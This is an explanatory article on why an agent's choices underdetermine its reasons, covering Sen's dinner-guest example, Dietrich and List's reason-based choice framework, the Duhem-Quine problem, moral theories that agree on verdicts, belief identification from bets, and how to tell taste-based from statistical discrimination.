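# Why an agent's choices do not settle its reasons, and what further evidence can

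## The polite dinner guest: one pattern of choice, several explanations

An agent's choices underdetermine its reasons when everything it has chosen fits two or more incompatible accounts of why it chose. An agent here is anything that picks among options, whether a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The problem arises in economics, psychology and the philosophy of action. Economists met it through revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work and infers what people want from what they pick. Philosophers met it when they asked what makes one reason the one a person acted on, when several would have justified the act. Researchers who study AI systems now face a version of it too, since they can record what a model does far more easily than they can find out what led to it.

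The problem matters in practice because two explanations that fit every past choice may predict different next choices, and because people often judge an act by the reason behind it.

A much-discussed example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) presents a version in which a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and small apples are on offer. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes an earlier version in Sen's own words, which does not mention size. In that version, a diner leaves the last apple in the basket and goes without, but happily takes an apple when there are two. In both versions, adding an option that the guest does not take changes the guest's choice among the others.

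### Why no ranking of the apples fits

A choice function is a record of which option or options an agent picks from each set of options it could face. Economists call such a set a menu. Writing C for the guest's choice function, the two observations are:

- C({large, medium, small}) = {medium}
- C({medium, small}) = {small}

In the standard theory, a preference is a ranking of options that allows ties. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, say that a ranking accounts for a choice function when, on every menu, the agent picks exactly those options that rank at least as high as everything else on that menu. Suppose the guest has a fixed ranking of the three apples.

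1. The guest takes the medium apple from the full bowl, so the medium apple ranks at least as high as the large one and at least as high as the small one.
2. Removing the large apple leaves the ranking of medium against small as it was.
3. In the smaller bowl, then, the medium apple still ranks at least as high as everything available, and the guest must pick it, either alone or in a tie with the small one.
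4. The guest picks only the small one, which contradicts step 3.

The guest violates contraction consistency, a modest requirement that an agent who picks an option from a menu still picks it when the menu shrinks without losing that option. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) count the closely related Chernoff condition among the weakest consistency conditions in the literature, and the guest violates that too.

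Yet most people would not call the guest irrational. Sen (1993) concluded from cases like this, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that one cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

A defender of fixed rankings can reply by describing the options more finely. "The medium apple when a larger one is there" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" could count as two options, and the guest could rank the first above the small apple and the second below it. But this kind of redescription has no natural stopping point. Dietrich and List consider the extreme case, in which every option is paired with the menu on which it appears. Each pair then occurs on only one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and some ranking fits any behaviour. The claim that the guest acts on a ranking can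 therefore be tested only together with a decision about what counts as the same option. That decision is an auxiliary assumption, a background assumption needed to derive predictions from an explanation. Even a sensible redescription doesn't explain why the guest should care whether a larger apple is in the bowl.

### Three explanations that do fit

One explanation is that the guest likes larger apples but thinks it impolite to take the largest on offer. Bossert and Suzumura model a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm rules out on that menu. The agent then picks the best of the remaining options. When the bowl holds all three apples, the norm rules out the large one, so the guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are on offer, the norm rules out the medium one, so the guest takes the small one.

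Another explanation is that the guest wants the host's approval. Such a guest does not care about manners for their own sake, but expects the host to think less of anyone who takes the largest apple. The guest therefore passes over the same apples as a polite guest would. Dietrich and List include approval-seeking among the hypotheses that yield the same choices as politeness.

Sen's story does not mention ripeness, but adding it allows a different kind of rival explanation. Suppose the guest wants the largest apple that is likely to be sound, and believes that the largest apple in any bowl is probably overripe. The guest would then take the medium apple from the full bowl and the small apple from the bowl without the large one. This belief would be strange in someone who had just watched the large apple being removed, since its removal does not make the medium apple riper. The belief is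 more plausible if the guest sees the two bowls on different evenings and treats being the largest in the bowl as a sign of having ripened longest.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw a distinction that separates the polite guest from the guest who worries about ripeness. Sometimes the agent's standard itself refers to the menu, as with the rule "do not take the largest", which nobody can state without mentioning the other options. In other cases the standard does not refer to the menu, which only gives the agent information. Their example of the second kind, from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, is a restaurant customer who orders fish when the choice is steak or fish, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve those, and a good restaurant can be trusted to cook steak well. Similarly,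 whether an apple is overripe does not depend on the apples around it, but the guest uses them to guess. The same pattern of choice can thus come from an unusual standard or from an ordinary standard combined with an unusual belief.

One can describe the pattern exactly without mentioning any motive. In *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, Baigent and Gaertner (1996) gave a full formal characterisation of an agent who takes the second largest item if one item is uniquely largest, and otherwise takes one of the largest. In *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, Lahiri (2000) pointed out that altruism leads to much the same behaviour as politeness, and asked what other considerations might make someone avoid the best.

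Explanations are choice-equivalent when they predict the same choices in every situation under consideration. Politeness, approval-seeking and the belief about ripeness are choice-equivalent over the seven possible menus of three apples. Three of these menus hold a single apple and leave the guest no choice, assuming that the guest has to take something. On the other four, all three explanations predict that the guest will take the medium apple from the full bowl or from the large and medium pair, and the small apple from either pair that includes it.

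A wider range of choices may distinguish these explanations. If the bowl holds two equally large apples and a small one, a polite guest can take a large one, because another just as large remains for someone else. A guest who distrusts the biggest fruit would probably avoid both large apples.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The same guest may think it rude to take the largest apple, value the host's good opinion, and have doubts about big apples. Each of these motives could explain taking the medium apple, but the guest did not necessarily act on all three.

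Donald Davidson wrote in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) that a person can have a reason for an act and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". A motivating reason is a consideration the agent actually acts on, as opposed to one that would justify the act. Showing only that the choice was reasonable, given something the guest wanted and believed, does not identify the guest's motivating reason.

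Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, breaks Davidson's account into two claims. The first is that the reason for which someone acts consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The second is that the attitude and belief cause the act. The approval-seeking guest wants to do what pleases the host and believes that leaving the largest apple will do so. An effect that the agent did not have in view is no part of the reason. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly warns a prowler. Similarly, a polite guest may win the host's approval without having acted to get it.

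Davidson's main argument for the causal claim was that he saw no other way to explain the "because" in "she did it because she had that reason". Philosophers still dispute this. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have each explained the "because" without appealing to causes, but defends the causal view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their acts. Davidson himself saw that causation alone is not enough. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. If that thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips, his desire and belief have caused him to loosen his grip, but he has not done so intentionally.

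The distinction between having a reason and acting on it does not depend on how this dispute ends, because both sides are trying to explain it. Even a complete list of the dinner guest's wants and beliefs might therefore not show which of them led to the choice.

### Too few choices, the wrong kind of evidence, or no fact at all

Several things could prevent an observer from telling why the guest took the medium apple, and each has a different remedy.

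The observer may have seen too little. After one dinner with the full bowl, a plain liking for medium-sized apples explains the choice as well as politeness does. Watching the guest choose from the smaller bowl rules out that explanation, because someone who likes medium apples best would take the medium one again. In ordinary preference theory, several rankings may fit an incomplete record, but Dietrich and List note that at most one fits once the record covers every menu of one or two options.

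Even if the observer sees the guest choose from all seven menus, any number of times, the three explanations still fit. Evidence underdetermines an explanation when it fits two or more incompatible explanations, whether or not one of them is true. After a single dinner, this underdetermination is temporary, and further choices from the same bowl may end it. But when all possible choices of this kind fit all three explanations, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as choices the guest makes away from the table or what the guest says about the choices.

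Explanations are indeterminate, by contrast, when there is no fact about which of them is true. Dietrich and List illustrate this with the utility numbers that economists assign to outcomes so that an agent's choices among gambles maximize expected utility. If the small apple gets 1 and the medium apple 2, adding 10 to every number gives 11 and 12 and predicts the same choices. The medium apple is worth twice as much to the guest as the small one on the first scale, but not on the second. Most economists would say that nothing in the guest makes one scale right and the other wrong, so there is nothing further to discover.

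Underdetermination does not imply indeterminacy, because a question can have a definite answer even when the evidence doesn't settle it. A letter that burned unread still had definite words in it. The guest's case is like the letter if preferences and reasons are real states of an agent, as mentalists hold, and like the utility scales if they are only ways of summarising behaviour, as behaviourists hold.

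### Measuring how far evidence favours one explanation

Discriminating evidence is evidence that is more probable under one explanation than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it discriminates. For explanations A and B it is

P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given B).

A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by this ratio.

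Dietrich and List mention that their guest takes larger apples at home. Suppose the observer learns that the guest, alone at home with a bowl of the same three sizes, once took the large one. To use invented but reasonable figures, suppose the probability of this is 0.8 if the guest's dinner choices come from politeness, and 0.1 if they come from the belief that the largest apple in any bowl is probably overripe. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. An observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at 8 to 1 for politeness, a probability of about 0.89 if these are the only two explanations.

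The same observation does not separate politeness from approval-seeking. With no host in the room, a guest who wanted approval is also free to take the large apple, so the probability is again 0.8, the ratio is 1, and the odds do not change. The choices at the dinner table do not separate any of the three explanations either. Each explanation predicts them with certainty, so every dinner contributes a ratio of 1, and the odds would be the same even after a thousand dinners.

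The ratio of 8 depends on the guest also being suspicious of the apples at home. A guest who chose those apples, and distrusts only fruit that other people have bought, might well take the large one there. For such a guest, the 0.1 should be closer to 0.8, which brings the ratio back towards 1.

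## Many sets of reasons for the same choices

If politeness explains the dinner guest's choices, it does so through a feature of the apples that the guest cares about, which is whether an apple is the largest on offer. Dietrich and List's 2016 framework puts explanations of this kind into a common form, so one can ask which patterns of choice they cover and how many different explanations fit the same pattern.

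In the framework, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties and ignores most of them. A shopper buying yoghurt may care whether a pot is low in fat and whether it tastes of fruit, but not whether the label has an odd number of letters. Some of the properties that people care about depend on what else is available, so Dietrich and List attach properties to an option together with a context. A context is a menu plus, where it matters, other circumstances such as the time of day or the music in the shop. Properties come in three kinds:

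- An option property depends only on the option. A low-fat yoghurt is low-fat in any shop.
- A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands.
- A relational property depends on both. The same yoghurt may be the cheapest on one shelf and not on another.

A reasons structure is a model of the agent. It has two parts, which together yield a choice. One is a salience function M, which lists the properties the agent cares about in each context K. The other is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same across contexts.

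1. List the properties that each available option has in context K.
2. Cross out every property that is not in M(K).
3. Choose the option whose remaining bundle ranks at least as high as the remaining bundle of every other option. If several options qualify, they tie.

In symbols, write P(x, K) for the properties that option x has in context K. What the agent sees in x is the overlap P(x, K) ∩ M(K), and the choice function is

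C(K) = {x in K : P(x, K) ∩ M(K) ≥ P(y, K) ∩ M(K) for every y in K},

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high as".

Dietrich and List add the constraint that an agent must care about the same things in any two contexts that share all their context properties. A modeller who says that a shopper's concerns changed between Monday and Tuesday therefore has to name some difference between the two days.

The salient properties stand for the agent's motivating reasons. This idea goes back to Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), in which an agent's motivating reasons and a way of weighing them determine its preferences.

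### Pauline and Coco

In an example that runs through the 2016 paper, several agents choose fruit from a bowl at a dinner party. Each kind of fruit comes in up to three sizes, and some bowls contain chocolate-covered pears. The modeller works with five properties. "Big", "medium" and "small" are option properties. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which a bowl has if it contains at least one chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has if it is not the last of its kind in the bowl.

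Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and apart from that she takes the largest she can. In every context, her salient properties are big, medium, small and polite. She ranks the bundles like this:

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}

When she chooses from two small apples and one big banana, each apple appears to her as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, so she takes an apple. If someone else takes an apple first, the remaining apple is the last of its kind and appears as {small}. She then takes the banana, since no polite choice is left and the banana is bigger.

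Coco, a chocoholic, picks any fruit when the bowl contains no chocolate. Nothing is salient for him, so every fruit appears to him as the same empty bundle and all of them tie. When the bowl contains chocolate, the smell makes him hungry and the three sizes become salient. He then ranks {big} above {medium} and {medium} above {small}, so he takes the largest fruit. For example, if he is offered a small apple and a big banana, he takes either, but if a small chocolate-covered pear is added, he takes the banana.

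Pauline's and Coco's choices both depend on context, but in different ways. Pauline always cares about the same things, one of which depends on what else is in the bowl. Coco cares only about the fruits' own sizes, and only in some contexts. Dietrich and List call Pauline's motivation context-related and Coco's context-variant. They associate context-related motivation with sophisticated conduct such as following norms, and context-variant motivation with lapses such as framing effects, in which a change of wording alone changes what people choose, though they do not claim that the match is perfect.

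### Which choices have an explanation, and how many

Most conceivable patterns of choice don't come from any reasons structure with these five properties. Dietrich and List prove that, once the modeller has fixed the list of candidate properties, a choice function has a reason-based explanation exactly when it meets two conditions:

- If two options in the same context have all the same properties, the agent chooses both or neither.
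- Say that bundle S has held its own against bundle T if the agent, in some context, chose an option with S while an option with T was available. Whenever a bundle on offer has held its own against every bundle on offer, the agent chooses an option with that bundle.

If an agent picks only the apples from a bowl of two big apples and two big bananas, it breaks the first condition, because all four fruits are big and polite and share the same bowl. No reasons structure with only these five properties can explain a fondness for apples, but adding the property "is an apple" makes it easy to explain.

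The theorem shows whether an explanation exists, but not how many there are. Coco's choices, for instance, have another explanation. Suppose that the properties salient to him are always big, medium, small and chocolate-offering, and that he ranks bundles that include chocolate-offering by size and all other bundles equally. The small apple and the big banana then appear to him as {small} and {big}, which tie. Once the pear is in the bowl, they appear as {small, chocolate-offering} and {big, chocolate-offering}, and he takes the banana. This explanation gives the same choice from every possible bowl as the earlier one.

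These accounts describe Coco's mind differently. On the original account, the smell of chocolate changes what he cares about. On the new one, he always cares about the same four things, but he values size only when chocolate is present. Dietrich and List prove that for any agent whose concerns shift with context, some reasons structure with constant concerns predicts the same choices. To construct it, the modeller takes every property that was salient in any context, makes it salient in all of them, adds all the context properties, and builds the effects of context into the ranking. Choices alone therefore never show that an agent's concerns shift, unless the modeller has independent grounds for ruling out some of the properties that this construction needs.

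The trick does not work in reverse. Offered one big apple and two big bananas, Pauline takes a banana. Since the fruits are the same size, a change in how much she cares about size cannot explain this choice, so with these five properties any explanation must include politeness. Choices can therefore rule out some reasons even when they leave several others possible.

### Caring about the benchmark, or caring about different things

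The difficulty with Coco also arises in real behaviour. Economists and psychologists call a choice reference-dependent when it depends on a benchmark, such as the status quo or the agent's previous choice. Dietrich and List consider an agent who always takes the option closest to an ideal that changes with the context. Suppose a shopper always buys the wine closest in price to the last bottle he bought, and the shop has one wine at £12 and one at £15. If his last bottle cost £10, he buys the £12 wine, because it is £2 away and the other is £5 away. If his last bottle cost £20, he buys the £15 wine, because it is £5 away and the other is £8 away.

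One explanation is that the shopper cares about how far a bottle's price is from the last price. This distance is a relational property, since the same £12 bottle is sometimes £2 and sometimes £8 away from the last price. On this explanation, his concerns never change, and he ranks smaller distances above larger ones.

The purchases also fit a shopper whose concerns change. After a £10 bottle he cares how far each wine's price is from £10, and after a £20 bottle he cares how far it is from £20. A £12 wine is £2 away from £10 in any context, so each concern is with an option property. Dietrich and List think constant concerns suggest a sophisticated agent, and shifting concerns a less than rational one. For them, choosing between the two explanations depends on the psychological question of whether the agent really cares about closeness to the benchmark or is influenced by it subconsciously.

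The shopper's future choices might help. Suppose he buys a £30 bottle for the first time, and next finds wines at £32 and £35. These are again £2 and £5 away from his last price, so if he cares about staying close to that price, he should buy the £32 bottle. The explanation by shifting concerns covers only what he cares about after a £10 and a £20 bottle, so it makes no prediction here. An observer could guess that his concern will now shift to £30, but that is an extra assumption. If he buys the £32 bottle, this somewhat supports the explanation by a constant concern, because his choice could more easily have proved that explanation wrong.

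Psychologists have documented a related pattern called the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Dietrich and List can explain this in the same two ways. The agent may always care how many available rivals an option beats outright, or each menu may make salient whether an option beats the particular rivals on it.

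### When every pattern has an explanation

The more candidate properties a modeller allows, the more patterns of choice the model can explain, and with enough properties it can explain any pattern. Suppose someone chooses from each menu by rolling a die, and the modeller allows properties of the form "the option is x and the context is K". The modeller can make all these properties salient in every context, and rank "x in K" at least as high as "y in K" whenever the die picked x while y was available in K. The resulting reasons structure reproduces the recorded choices exactly. The theorem's two conditions no longer rule anything out, because no two options share a bundle and no bundle appears in more than one context.

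Such an explanation only repeats the record. Dietrich and List compare it to someone who, when asked why she chose teaching over banking, says she preferred it. The explanation also yields no predictions, because a new context brings new properties that the ranking does not cover.

Ordinary preference theory, which ranks options without mentioning their properties, has the same problem. As with the dinner guest's apples, a ranking can fit any behaviour if the modeller treats the same option on different menus as different options.

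Bhattacharyya and colleagues look for a middle course. They count an item on two menus as two different options only if the two cases differ in some feature that the agent's standard refers to. Suppose the standard is that a polite person does not take the only fruit of its type. An apple from a tray with two apples is then the same option as an apple from a tray with three, but an apple from a tray with only one is a different option. The same option recurs often enough for choices to conflict, so the claim that the agent acts on a ranking can be tested again. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that drawing these distinctions requires some idea of the agent's standard, and they hold that redescribing the options leaves Sen's argument about motives intact.

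The difficulty also arises outside the study of choice. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis in physics yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford calls this holist underdetermination. He distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well, as Coco's choices support both accounts of him.

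Astronomers have dealt with failed predictions by changing an auxiliary assumption, with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations of where an eighth planet would be led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it.

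In a reason-based explanation, the list of candidate properties is an auxiliary assumption of this kind. Suppose that Pauline takes the last banana although the bowl still holds several apples. An observer can conclude that she doesn't care about politeness after all, or that she does but the list needs another property, such as "the host urged her to take it". Her choice fits both explanations. If other guests heard the host urge her, there is independent evidence for the new property, as there was for Neptune. If the only evidence for it is the choice it was added to explain, the property may well not be real, just as Vulcan wasn't.

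A particular reasons structure can always be refuted, because it predicts definite choices. The looser claim that some reasons structure lies behind an agent's choices can be refuted only if the modeller has kept the list of possible reasons short. Dietrich and List compare drawing up this list to choosing variables for a regression, where a statistician should be generous but not unreasonably so.

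### Choosing among the explanations that fit

Even with a sensible list of properties, several explanations may fit the same choices. Dietrich and List propose three sorts of criteria for choosing among them: parsimony, whether a property makes an observable difference to choice, and data other than choices, such as verbal reports.

For parsimony, a modeller should prefer explanations with few salient properties, with salient properties that change little from context to context, and with a ranking that covers few bundles. These aims can conflict, as they do in Coco's case. If his concerns shift, he has three salient properties in some bowls and none in others, and his ranking covers four bundles (one for each size, plus the empty bundle). If his concerns are constant, he has four salient properties in every bowl, and his ranking covers six bundles, because each size can occur with or without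 chocolate. The first explanation uses fewer properties and a smaller ranking, but only the second keeps the salient properties the same across contexts. Dietrich and List acknowledge this trade-off but do not say how many extra properties a modeller should accept for more stability.

It is also unclear why the simpler account of a person should be the true one. Dietrich and List argue that an explanation without psychological grounding fits past choices by coincidence, and so is likely to fail in new contexts. This is a good reason to want psychologically accurate explanations, but it does not show that the most parsimonious explanation is the accurate one, and people's motives are often messy.

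The difference-making criterion has a firmer basis in behaviour. Roughly, a property is salient in a context if adding it to an option or removing it changes what the agent chooses there. The choices compared must come from contexts with the same context properties. Someone's choice of moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is not evidence about whether she cares about sun protection on a sunny day.

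For Coco, this criterion favours shifting concerns, because making a fruit bigger changes his choice from a bowl with chocolate but not from a bowl without. However, the criterion is biased against the other account. "Chocolate-offering" is a property of the whole bowl, so nobody can remove it from one fruit and leave it with the others. It can therefore never pass the test, even if Coco cared about the presence of chocolate all along.

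### Red cups and blue cups

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a simple problem for the framework. Suppose you prefer a cup of coffee to a cup of peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A model in which the only salient property is the colour of the cup predicts your choice correctly, even though the colour is not one of your reasons.

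Taste and colour are one property each, so parsimony does not favour either as the explanation. The difference-making criterion can help if someone is able to change the cups. Someone could offer the drinker coffee in a red cup or a white one. If she has no preference, the colour does not matter to her. If she insists on the red cup, the colour matters at least somewhat, and a choice between coffee in a blue cup and tea in a red one would show whether it outweighs the taste.

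The test fails if the coffee always comes in a red cup. Dietrich and List restrict their formal version of it to sets of contexts in which properties can vary separately, and here taste and cup colour cannot. Most people would still say that the drinker chose the coffee for its taste, because they know that people seldom choose drinks by the colour of the cup. A modeller can use this knowledge to leave cup colour off the list of candidate properties. That is a reasonable auxiliary assumption, but it rests on evidence about other people's reasons, not on this drinker's choices.

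Schwarz also objects that the framework gives no informative account of what makes a property salient. One could say that a property is salient if it is a reason for the agent's preferences, which would exclude the colour of the cup, but then one could not use salience to explain what reasons are. This objection is serious if the framework is meant to analyse what it is to act for a reason. It matters less if the framework is used to state rival hypotheses about an agent and derive what each predicts, because a hypothesis can use the notion of a reason without defining it.

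Another example from Schwarz shows that the framework leaves out a whole class of reasons. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, "because it is raining" is a good answer. But the rain is not part of what makes carrying the umbrella attractive to you. You want to stay warm and dry, and it will be raining whether you carry an umbrella or not. The rain is a reason because it affects whether the umbrella will get you what you want. Schwarz concludes that some reasons are things that ultimately matter to the agent, while others are grounds for thinking that an option will promote those things. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind. Explanations that depend on what the agent believes, such as the guest's suspicion that the largest apple is overripe, therefore need more than a list of salient properties and a ranking.

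### Moral theories that agree on what to do

Moral theories raise the same problem, with verdicts in place of choices. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) treats a moral theory's verdicts as a function that picks out the permissible options in each context. A reasons structure underlies the verdicts, and here it specifies which properties are morally relevant in each context and which bundles of them outweigh which others. Theories with different reasons structures can permit exactly the same acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit famously argued that the best versions of three rival traditions in ethics (consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism) largely agree in their recommendations, though they reach them by different routes.

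Only some disagreements between theories show up in their verdicts. Relativists, in Dietrich and List's sense, hold that different things matter in different contexts, while universalists hold that the same things matter everywhere. The construction that gave Coco constant concerns also gives every relativist theory with a reasons structure a universalist counterpart with identical verdicts, so a list of verdicts never shows which of the two a theorist is. But a theorist who forbids taking the largest slice of cake on offer, whichever slice that is, must attach importance to something besides the slices themselves, unless one describes them so finely that each exists on only one menu.

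Dietrich and List give the example of two fathers, Alf and Bert, and their children, Alfie and Bertie. A moral theory tells each father to promote the welfare of both children, but to give his own child's welfare twice the weight. Dietrich and List show that more than one reasons structure yields these verdicts. In one structure, the children are identified by name. The relevant properties are Alfie's welfare, Bertie's welfare and who is choosing, and Alfie's welfare counts double if the chooser is Alf, as Bertie's does if the chooser is Bert. In another, the children are identified by their relation to the chooser. The relevant properties are the welfare of the chooser's own child and the welfare of the other child, and the first counts double.

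Suppose Alf must choose between an outing that gives Alfie 6 units of welfare and Bertie 2, and another that gives Alfie 3 and Bertie 7. With Alfie's welfare doubled, the outings score 14 and 13, so under both structures Alf should choose the outing that is better for Alfie. The structures also prescribe the same option in every other choice the fathers could face, as long as Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's.

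Now suppose that Alf becomes Bertie's adoptive father and Bert becomes Alfie's. Alf should still favour Alfie under the structure that works by name, but he should count Bertie double under the one that works by parenthood. In the second case, the outings score 10 and 17, and he should choose the one that is better for Bertie. The two structures now lead to different verdicts because the adoptions separate two facts that had always gone together, being Alf and being Alfie's father. Similarly, in the café with red and blue cups, only a situation that separates taste from colour can reveal which of them the drinker cares about.

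Other pairs of theories agree in every possible case, so no new case will separate them. Philosophers disagree about how much the choice between such theories matters. Douglas Portmore, whom Dietrich and List quote, holds that the theories remain distinct because they differ about what makes acts right. Jamie Dreier thinks the choice doesn't matter much. Dietrich and List agree with Portmore, and argue that anyone who cares why an act is right, as well as whether it is, should too.

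## Beliefs, desires and rationality can be traded against one another

Dietrich and List's reasons structures describe agents who know what each option is like. Most real choices also depend on what the agent expects to happen, as in Schwarz's umbrella example. An observer must then infer both the agent's desires and its beliefs from the same choices, and a mistake about one can cancel out a mistake about the other.

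### Bets on the rain

Suppose Ann and Ben can choose among bets that pay one sum of money if it rains tomorrow and another if it stays dry. Ann gives rain a probability of 1/2, but money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, because she would need a taxi. Ben gives rain a probability of 2/3, and money is worth the same to him in any weather. They value a bet that pays x pounds in the rain and y pounds in dry weather as follows:

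- Ann: (1/2 × 2x) + (1/2 × y) = x + y/2
- Ben: (2/3 × x) + (1/3 × y) = 2/3 × (x + y/2)

Ben's figure is always two thirds of Ann's, so they rank all bets in the same order. For both of them, a pound paid if it rains is worth two pounds paid if it stays dry. Both would choose a bet that pays £10 if it rains over one that pays £18 if it stays dry, and both would switch if the £18 became £22.

Many other combinations give the same ranking. Someone who gives rain a probability of only 1/10 will choose the same bets if money is worth 18 times as much to her in the rain. Tsakas (2025) states the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. An agent's choices stay the same under any other set of probabilities that gives every state of the world some chance, provided her utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. The product of probability and utility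 is then unchanged in every state, and that product is all an observer can learn from her bets.

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954, a foundation of decision theory, rules this out only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Given that assumption, Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one set of probabilities accounts for them. Ann meets the consistency conditions just as Ben does, so an economist who applied the theorem to her choices would conclude that she gives rain a probability of 2/3. When the economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter, Savage admitted it was serious but said he would put up with it until someone found a better approach.

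Tsakas adapts the example from that correspondence. A neurological illness has paralysed a man, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She would enjoy extra money much more if he recovered. Her bets on his recovery therefore reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value the winnings, and nobody can tell from the bets how much each contributes.

Most solutions require another kind of choice. As Tsakas recounts, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed in 1990 to let the agent compare prizes in different states. Ann could say whether she would rather have £10 in a rainy world or £15 in a dry one. Her answer would show what money is worth to her in each, but the choice is hypothetical because no one can let her choose the weather. Edi Karni's 1999 method uses real bets, but it approaches the agent's true belief only as the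 stakes grow without limit. Other economists, beginning with Jacques Drèze in 1961, have studied agents who can influence which state occurs.

Tsakas's own solution uses ordinary bets about something else. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it, where he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but for any given state of his health, she does not care which he got. If she bets on "drug" or "placebo" and the bet counts only if he recovers, her choice therefore reveals a belief undistorted by her wishes. The same is true of a bet that counts only if he does not recover.

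Suppose these bets show that she gives "drug" a probability of 3/4 if he recovers and 1/3 if he does not. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. Since she knows that the chance of the drug is 1/2, her beliefs must satisfy

(3/4 × r) + (1/3 × (1 − r)) = 1/2,

which gives r = 0.4. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of the placebo gives 0.2, which is what she thought his chances were before anyone mentioned a drug.

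The method still assumes that she cares about the treatment only for its effect on his recovery. This assumption would fail if the drug had bad side effects, but it is far more plausible than the one it replaces, that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

### Dislike, accurate belief or false belief

The same difficulty affects attempts to explain discrimination. An employer who offers less to members of one group may dislike them, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they do worse work. Economists call the first taste-based discrimination and the second statistical discrimination, and have usually assumed that the beliefs are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 empirical papers from ten leading journals. Researchers tested whether discrimination came from tastes or beliefs in 49 of them, but tested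 whether the beliefs were wrong in only seven.

Bohren and colleagues show in a model why this matters. An employer sees an applicant's test score, which is an imperfect sign of productivity, and combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the applicant's group. In their numerical illustration, the employer's estimate works out as 0.8 times the score plus 0.2 times the believed group average. The employer believes that men average 5 and hires a man whose estimated productivity is at least 6, which requires a score of 6.25. From women the employer requires a score of 6.75. Several explanations fit:

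| Explanation | Believed average for women | Estimated productivity required of women | Score required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike only | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Low opinion only | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Some of each | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |

Suppose the true average for women is 4.5. A researcher who knows this, and assumes that the employer knows it too, will choose the last row and conclude that the employer is prejudiced. But the employer may not dislike women and may just be wrong about their average.

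Giving the employer more information about each applicant would help show whether it dislikes women or has a low opinion of them, whereas observing more hiring decisions of the same kind would not. With more test scores, an employer relies less on beliefs about the group, but dislike continues to affect the decision. If applicants took ten such tests instead of one, the difference between the average scores required of women and men would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05 if it came only from a low opinion of women, but only to 0.41 if it came only from dislike. Bohren and colleagues point out that this works only if the extra scores come from the same sort of test, because an employer may think that different tests are informative about different groups.

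They also ran an experiment online. They asked 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 of these workers' profiles, which gave age, gender and country along with details such as a favourite film. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. An employer who hired someone earned a cent for each correct answer, minus the wage, under rules that made it best to state one's true maximum. The employers then estimated the average score of each group. The gaps were as follows:

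| | Wage offers (cents) | Actual scores | Employers' estimates of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, apparently because they wrongly expected Indians to do much better. Their offers to Indians were higher by slightly less than that belief would justify. Indians scored no better than Americans, so a researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would infer a taste for hiring Indians. For gender, the same researcher would infer a preference for women worth 2.27 cents, because men's advantage in pay was much smaller than their advantage in scores. Using the employers' own estimates reduces the inferred preference to 0.84 cents.

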